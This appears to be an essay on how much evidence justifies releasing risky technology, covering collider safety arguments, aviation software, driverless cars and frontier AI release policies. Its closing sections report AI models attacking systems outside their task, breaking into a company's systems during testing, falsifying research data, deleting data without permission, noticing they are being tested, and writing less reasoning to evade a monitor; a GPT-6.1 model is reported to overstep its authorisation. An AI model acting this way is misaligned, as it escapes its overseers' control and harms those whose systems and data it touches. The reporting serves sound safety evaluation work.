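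A catastrophe would therefore require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that lose their charge without evaporating, and an error in the calculation about white dwarfs, each of which is unlikely. This argument is much better evidence of safety than the original comparison with cosmic rays hitting the Earth, and it doesn't depend on Hawking radiation.

### A tiny chance of killing everyone

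Kent's main objection was that the bounds on the risk were not low enough. Over ten years, the bound from Dar and colleagues comes to one in 50 million. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, this allows up to 120 expected deaths. The one-in-100,000 bound allows 60,000. These are averages over all possible outcomes, and in almost all of them nobody dies. But Kent argued that officials would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a rational, risk-averse society should consider a tiny chance of killing everyone at least as bad.

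Some physicists misread their own upper bounds on the risk of catastrophe. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten years of operation allows one expected catastrophe over that time. Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

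Kent compared these bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which he interpreted as rejecting any risk greater than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. For a disaster that would kill everyone alive, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations lowered the limit to 10⁻²².

De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others at the two laboratories considered an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid, which has about a 10⁻⁹ chance of doing so each year. Kent replied that a natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everybody dies eventually. A stronger objection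 is that his limits ignore the benefits of research, which might save many lives. Kent partly accepted this, but answered that such benefits would justify taking the risk without making it negligible.

The 120 deaths are an upper limit rather than an estimate, and Kent himself wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. His argument refutes the claim that the bounds alone were reassuring, and Busza and colleagues withdrew that claim. They still considered the theoretical case against strangelets strong enough, so the question became how far to trust a theoretical case.

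### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a safety report concludes that the risk is one in a billion, it gives the risk only on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add:

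P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Each term on the right is the probability of the case multiplied by the probability of disaster in that case:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the stated risk is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 10⁻⁴. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The total is about 100 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table shows how the total changes with the inputs.

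| Stated risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. As the second row shows, such a low estimate adds almost nothing to our assurance of safety unless the argument behind it is almost as unlikely to be wrong.

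Past errors give a rough estimate of the chance that a paper is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Another method is to count the steps in a paper's argument. The paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

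Ord and colleagues also divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the basic physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

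The RHIC review also had a flaw. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that we could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had already been running for five years.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how plausible the disaster is without that argument. For strangelets, stable strange matter must exist, some of it must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make it. If each condition had a one-in-20 chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three would be one in 8,000, or about 10⁻⁴. But these chances are guesses, and we cannot check them against any record of past events.

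With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 10⁻⁷ meant 650 expected deaths. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were 1,000 times smaller, the figure would be about seven, mostly from the stated risk. Ord and colleagues reasonably concluded that CERN needed further work on these inputs before relying on its safety report, but their formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. It also doesn't forbid every action that might conceivably destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, there is no reason to think that dropping a pencil is riskier than not dropping it.

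### What independent review adds

A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, would both fail once in a million cases, as in the last row of the table. But if both rely on an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000. Giddings and Mangano's paper is strong partly because it offers several arguments, and the one about white dwarfs still holds if the theory of black hole evaporation is wrong.

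Brookhaven's director asked Busza and colleagues to gather the arguments addressing the safety of each disaster scenario, rather than to look for a way RHIC could fail. *The Black Hole Case* reports that all five members of CERN's 2008 review group came from its own theory division, although one version of the group's report gives Igor Tkachev a different affiliation. Mangano, another member, had also co-written the main paper on black holes.

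Ord and colleagues recommend that outsiders repeat the calculations and that a "red team" argue for the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. The teams would then criticise each other's work and revise their own. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had earlier asked for a devil's advocate, because an error rate that scientists tolerate in everyday research is alarming when the question is whether everyone might die.

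Kent also wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, as some people now want for superintelligence. No such limit existed for RHIC. He understood that the American government had approved the collider based partly on the review's first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval after Busza and colleagues withdrew their claim that the bounds were reassuring.

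## Flight software and driverless cars

Physicists had to judge the colliders' safety by argument because even one dangerous collision would have been unacceptable. Engineers can test an airliner's software as often as they like, but they also rely largely on argument, because the safety standard is too strict for testing to show that the software meets it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen even once in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

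According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the number comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion flight hours. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a failure with this probability has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

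### Three billion hours

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many hours.

For hardware, engineers can often avoid such a test by measuring the parts separately. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two pumps that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it fails whenever an input exposes one, so a second computer running the same program would fail at the same moment if given the same inputs.

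*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined several ways to shorten the test. Running many copies of a system at once does not help enough. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years, on average, before one failed.

Another method is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the standard, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

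Engineers can also ask separate teams to write three versions of a program and have the computers vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours, but if they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

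Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit through a different calculation. If we know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 0.1% chance of another million. For a 50% chance of another billion, we would need to have seen a billion already.

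Other evidence, such as a company's record on earlier projects, could justify more confidence than this. But if all ten earlier projects succeeded and we had no prior opinion about the company's methods, the chance that the next one succeeds would be 11 in 12. We would also need to know that the first ten had met the standard, which would take a vast amount of operating time. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the aircraft or its pilots.

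### What regulators accept instead

Manufacturers begin by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or acted when it shouldn't. The answer determines how rare the failure must be and the level of care that DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard since 2011, requires from programmers.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
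|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, and meeting them is not always enough. A single failure must not be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, unless the FAA agrees that it is so physically implausible that it will never happen. Designers therefore add backups, keep them separate from the main systems so that one failure doesn't disable both, and include warnings to the crew when something breaks.

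For complex software, the FAA accepts evidence about how the programmers worked, because testing every possible state of the system is impossible or impractical. At level A, DO-178C sets 71 objectives. Programmers must trace the code back to written requirements, people who did not write the code must check much of the work, and tests must show that each condition in a decision affects the result. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning. The tests must cover the case where both conditions are true and the two cases where only one is.

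This is good evidence that the programmers found many of their mistakes and that the code meets its requirements, but it doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from measures of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

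Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding an extremely low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Some defenders of the standard have since used the same point to argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators should then admit how uncertain they are and treat deployment as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. For example, nobody has recorded how often a property that engineers "proved" turns out to be false.

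Service records can reveal faults that the process missed, but slowly. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down by itself, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight-control computers could not handle an unusual pattern of false readings from a faulty unit. Airbus A330s and similar A340s had flown more than 28 million hours without this flaw causing such a dive. Even a clean record that long supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times weaker than required.

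A regulator can also avoid relying so heavily on software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, under British nuclear guidance assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safety system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened in Ethiopia the following March,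 and 157 people died.

Boeing had classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with standard controls. The rules allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't cover it. Boeing could therefore let MCAS rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. During development, Boeing also increased the distance MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

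The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had only partly tested its assumption about pilots. Boeing's pilots had dealt with the unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause it. On the two flights that crashed, the sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

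MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more careful programming would not have prevented the crashes. The mistake was in the hazard class, which determined the acceptable failure rate, the number of sensors and the level of software checking. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

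The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of pilot error. A manufacturer may assume the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and their workload isn't excessive. But the FAA rewrote its guidance in 2024, partly because Congress had told it to make manufacturers document pilot response times. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise the warning in time, and consider what happens if they don't.

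Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that costly analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and does not blame the errors on wickedness. The 737 MAX fits his description, although Boeing had a commercial reason to prefer the lower hazard class because it was trying to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

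### How many miles a driverless car needs

A driverless car has an easier target than an airliner, because the usual comparison is with human drivers, who have far more fatal accidents. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need

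3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the cars would need about 435 million miles.

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time, because we would expect three deaths in 275 million miles and the test allows none. Cars twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and cars ten times as safe about 74%.

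Smaller improvements take far more evidence to demonstrate because researchers have to distinguish two similar death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation. But injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner.

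### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo doesn't pass their test, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and compares less severe outcomes instead.

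| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records in the five areas where Waymo operates (Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area). Waymo's researchers weighted these figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They counted every crash in which another vehicle or person touched a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. Among crashes that caused an injury, front-to-rear collisions fell least, by 48%, while crashes at intersections fell by 96%.

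Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only three serious crashes, the plausible range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human figure as exact. The evidence from individual cities is weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

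The larger doubts are about whether the comparison is fair. Waymo employees designed it, but peer-reviewed journals have published their methods, and anyone can download the data. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers raised the human injury figure using a government estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The result also doesn't seem to depend on comparing new cars with old ones. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

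The figures come from cities with little snow and exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. The figures also don't account for the time of day, though human drivers crash more often late at night. Remote staff advise the cars in confusing situations, so the results reflect the whole service. The evidence is strong that this service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on city streets in mild climates, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter or how a competitor's cars perform.

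### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Waymo cites another RAND study to explain why it doesn't wait until its cars are perfect. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly the cars improved and people adopted them. Waiting didn't lead to fewer deaths in any of the 30-year scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

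A simplified calculation shows how this result arises. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die in the United States if humans did all the driving, and driverless cars replace 10% of that driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 400 deaths a year, so waiting ten years for better ones would mean 4,000 more deaths. Cars that are 90% safer would prevent 3,600 deaths a year, or 3,200 more than the first cars. If early release delayed the better cars by 15 months, it would therefore cancel the 4,000 lives saved over ten years, whereas bringing them forward by 15 months would double the number saved.

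The case for early release therefore depends heavily on how it affects later progress. Kalra and Groves had good reason to think that experience on the road would help developers improve their cars. But a bad accident could turn regulators or the public against the technology. In October 2023 a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. The accident did not stop the development of driverless cars elsewhere, and Waymo kept expanding.

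The study's more permissive policy also requires knowing that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing this from deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Americans drive that far in six days, but a pilot fleet never could, so only a wide release could produce the evidence needed to justify one. A regulator who released cars that seemed slightly safer might be releasing slightly more dangerous ones. Requiring a large improvement avoids some of this difficulty, because it takes far fewer miles to detect.

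Kalra and Groves also counted all deaths equally. Driverless cars could reduce total deaths while killing some people who would have survived with human drivers, and those people might be pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment. Waymo's figures show no sign of risk shifting to pedestrians, since injury crashes involving them fell by 93%.

### After a software update

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. Combining those miles shows the service's overall effect, but the cars on the road today run only the latest version. If a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death, its own record can show only that it causes fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate.

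Miles driven with the older version are still relevant if the new version is very similar, but it is hard to say how relevant. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the fault would double the rate of fatal crashes, the expected rate rises by only 1%, but if it would make them 100 times as frequent, the expected rate roughly doubles. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to safety-critical software. A bad fix could do any amount of damage, and the surest way to rule one out is to run the repaired program for a long time.

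A software update that causes no new problems may still fail to fix the old one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about an update meant to solve the problem. No child was hurt, so the danger would not have shown up in crash figures.

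Waymo decides whether a new version is ready by testing it with methods such as simulation and preparing a safety case. The crash figures play no part in that decision, but they later provide a check on whether the process worked. Aviation regulators also rely on the developer's process before release, but driverless cars crash often enough that the process can be judged by its results within a few years.

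### The careful and competent driver

Being safer than the average driver is a modest goal, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, and to permit pilot taxi and bus services from 2026.

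The United Nations uses nearly the same phrase in its vehicle rules, which many countries apply. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways. It includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to notice that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If the modelled driver would avoid the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

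In January 2026 a UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The text again sets the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. A manufacturer must present a safety case and submit to an audit of how it manages safety. Its cars must pass track and road tests, and it must report problems that arise once the cars are in use. The United States, where Waymo has driven these miles, requires no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and some states require permits for driverless services.

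The British and UN standards therefore have similar aims, but Regulation 157 assesses a system on particular manoeuvres, which a test track can reproduce, while the British Act also requires an improvement in road safety as a whole, which will show up only in accident records. Either standard is hard to check against crash data. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody can calculate those drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction becomes about 64% when measured against them.

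## How AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release

The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly decide for themselves how much evidence of safety to require and whether a model meets that standard. Under the planned UN rules, by contrast, a carmaker will have to have its safety management audited before it can sell an automated car.

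*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compares three early company policies that have much the same structure. The company names a dangerous capability and the level at which a model would need stronger safeguards. It tests for the capability during training, before release and afterwards, and tries to get the model's best performance in those tests. If the model reaches the level, the company must apply the safeguards, and if they are inadequate, it must halt development or deployment.

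OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the Critical level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May covering its duties under Californian and European law.

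The people who apply these policies mostly work for the AI companies themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

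### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make biological or similar weapons. In one trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and a good plan is still far from a working weapon, so Anthropic did not conclude that the model could give that much help. But it had ruled this out for earlier models and could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. They included programs that scan conversations for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

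In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI treated it as having High biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This practice shifts the burden of proof, because the company must apply the safeguards unless tests rule out the capability. The Wingspread participants wanted a similar shift, but they were thinking of prohibition, whereas both of these products went on sale. When the company is too cautious, users lose some answers rather than the whole product. In one test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a recent OpenAI model with its safeguards on refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

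Once a company starts treating its models as high-risk as a precaution, it may find it hard to stop. OpenAI still treats its newest flagship as having High capability in biology as a precaution because the model scored above the warning level on three of four tests, though OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. Unless someone develops harder tests or studies what novices can do in a real laboratory, every later model will look at least as risky.

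### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, the same rule led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

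A few weeks earlier, during a test of their hacking ability, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August.

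OpenAI concluded on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but this was weak evidence because it had probably learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used another it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

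OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the trials that produced the strongest evidence for the Critical level. Experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering hints. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a widely used browser, in a build that lacked some of the usual defences, and needed 12 more hours to attack the official release. It gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The outside evidence for the Critical level was therefore weaker than OpenAI's own. If OpenAI was wrong to apply the label, it erred on the side of caution, because the label only triggers more safeguards.

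OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with most of its hacking ability restricted. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, while a version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Astra itself refused 91.5% of cyber requests that OpenAI wrote to trick it, up from 59% for Sol. Separate monitors check the requests it fails to refuse. They also look for harmful actions that no user requested, and they can stop a task.

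The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, both using an internal report. OpenAI gave the public a summary that left out details that might help attackers. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard that sets no maximum probability. The FAA's standard for airliners does set one, although manufacturers can't show by testing that they meet it. As with Boeing and the 737 MAX, the company that stood to gain from a release also judged how dangerous it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

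### What outsiders could check

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, including Irregular, SecureBio, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

| Tester | Question | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Can Astra break into real software? | It solved 86 of 226 challenges | It solved none of the seven hardest |
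| UK AI Security Institute | Does Astra attack systems outside its task? | Yes, in 60 of 499 simulated runs, but in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly excluded the internet | Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation |
| Apollo Research | Does Astra falsify data in a research task? | Yes, in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol | Testing lasted three days |
| SecureBio | Do the safeguards block dangerous biology requests? | They blocked 82.9% | The unblocked answers may vary in how dangerous they are |

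Tests of hacking ability are easier to interpret than tests of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to what its developers and users intend. A working attack proves that the model can attack, but a model that behaves well in a test may not do so outside it. At the highest setting, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples, so Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The UK institute raised the opposite possibility, that Astra attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as fake. But the institute also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real security incidents.

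OpenAI's largest alignment test replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged 73 of Sol's, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor did not classify any action by either model as part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks, so a million similar tasks could still include up to about 55.

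Even this bound requires the monitor to recognise harmful plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, researchers instructed Astra to attack a forbidden target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, caught every attack. This result is reassuring about conspicuous sabotage, but less reassuring about a model that deliberately does poor work, because its actions look like honest mistakes.

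*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that a model so aware of tests and so good at evading monitors gives little reason to trust its alignment, but that Astra is still much safer than Sol for everyday work. Both judgements fit the evidence, because the tests are better at comparing the two models than at measuring how safe either one is. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

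### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI both produced the evidence and judged it. It appears to have applied the standard it had set out for Astra, under which a model with such hacking ability needs very good alignment, and monitoring is only a second layer of defence. Outsiders had much less evidence to examine than they had for Astra. They could not tell from the newspaper's account how often the new model overstepped, or whether the tests it failed were ones Astra had passed or harder ones. The decision shows that poor test results can stop a planned release even when the delay hurts the company, but it gives little indication of how bad the results have to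 be.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case would set out the decision to release a model so that others could examine each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The safety case gives an argument connecting the evidence to a claim, and lists the doubts that could defeat that argument. It covers only a stated use, so it may no longer hold when a company puts the same model to a new one. OpenAI did this with Astra in late September, when it introduced "dots", Astra-powered agents that run all the time.

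The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, an argument that the model cannot cause the harm in question. OpenAI's reasons for placing Astra below the Critical level in biology illustrate this kind of argument, though OpenAI did not present them that way.

The claim is that Astra could not help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. The argument is that the expert would need to predict how changes to proteins and viruses affect what they do, so a model that predicts this poorly would be little help. The evidence is four tests in which Astra, or a version of it trained not to refuse, scored below OpenAI's warning level.

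| What the model had to predict | Best Astra score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

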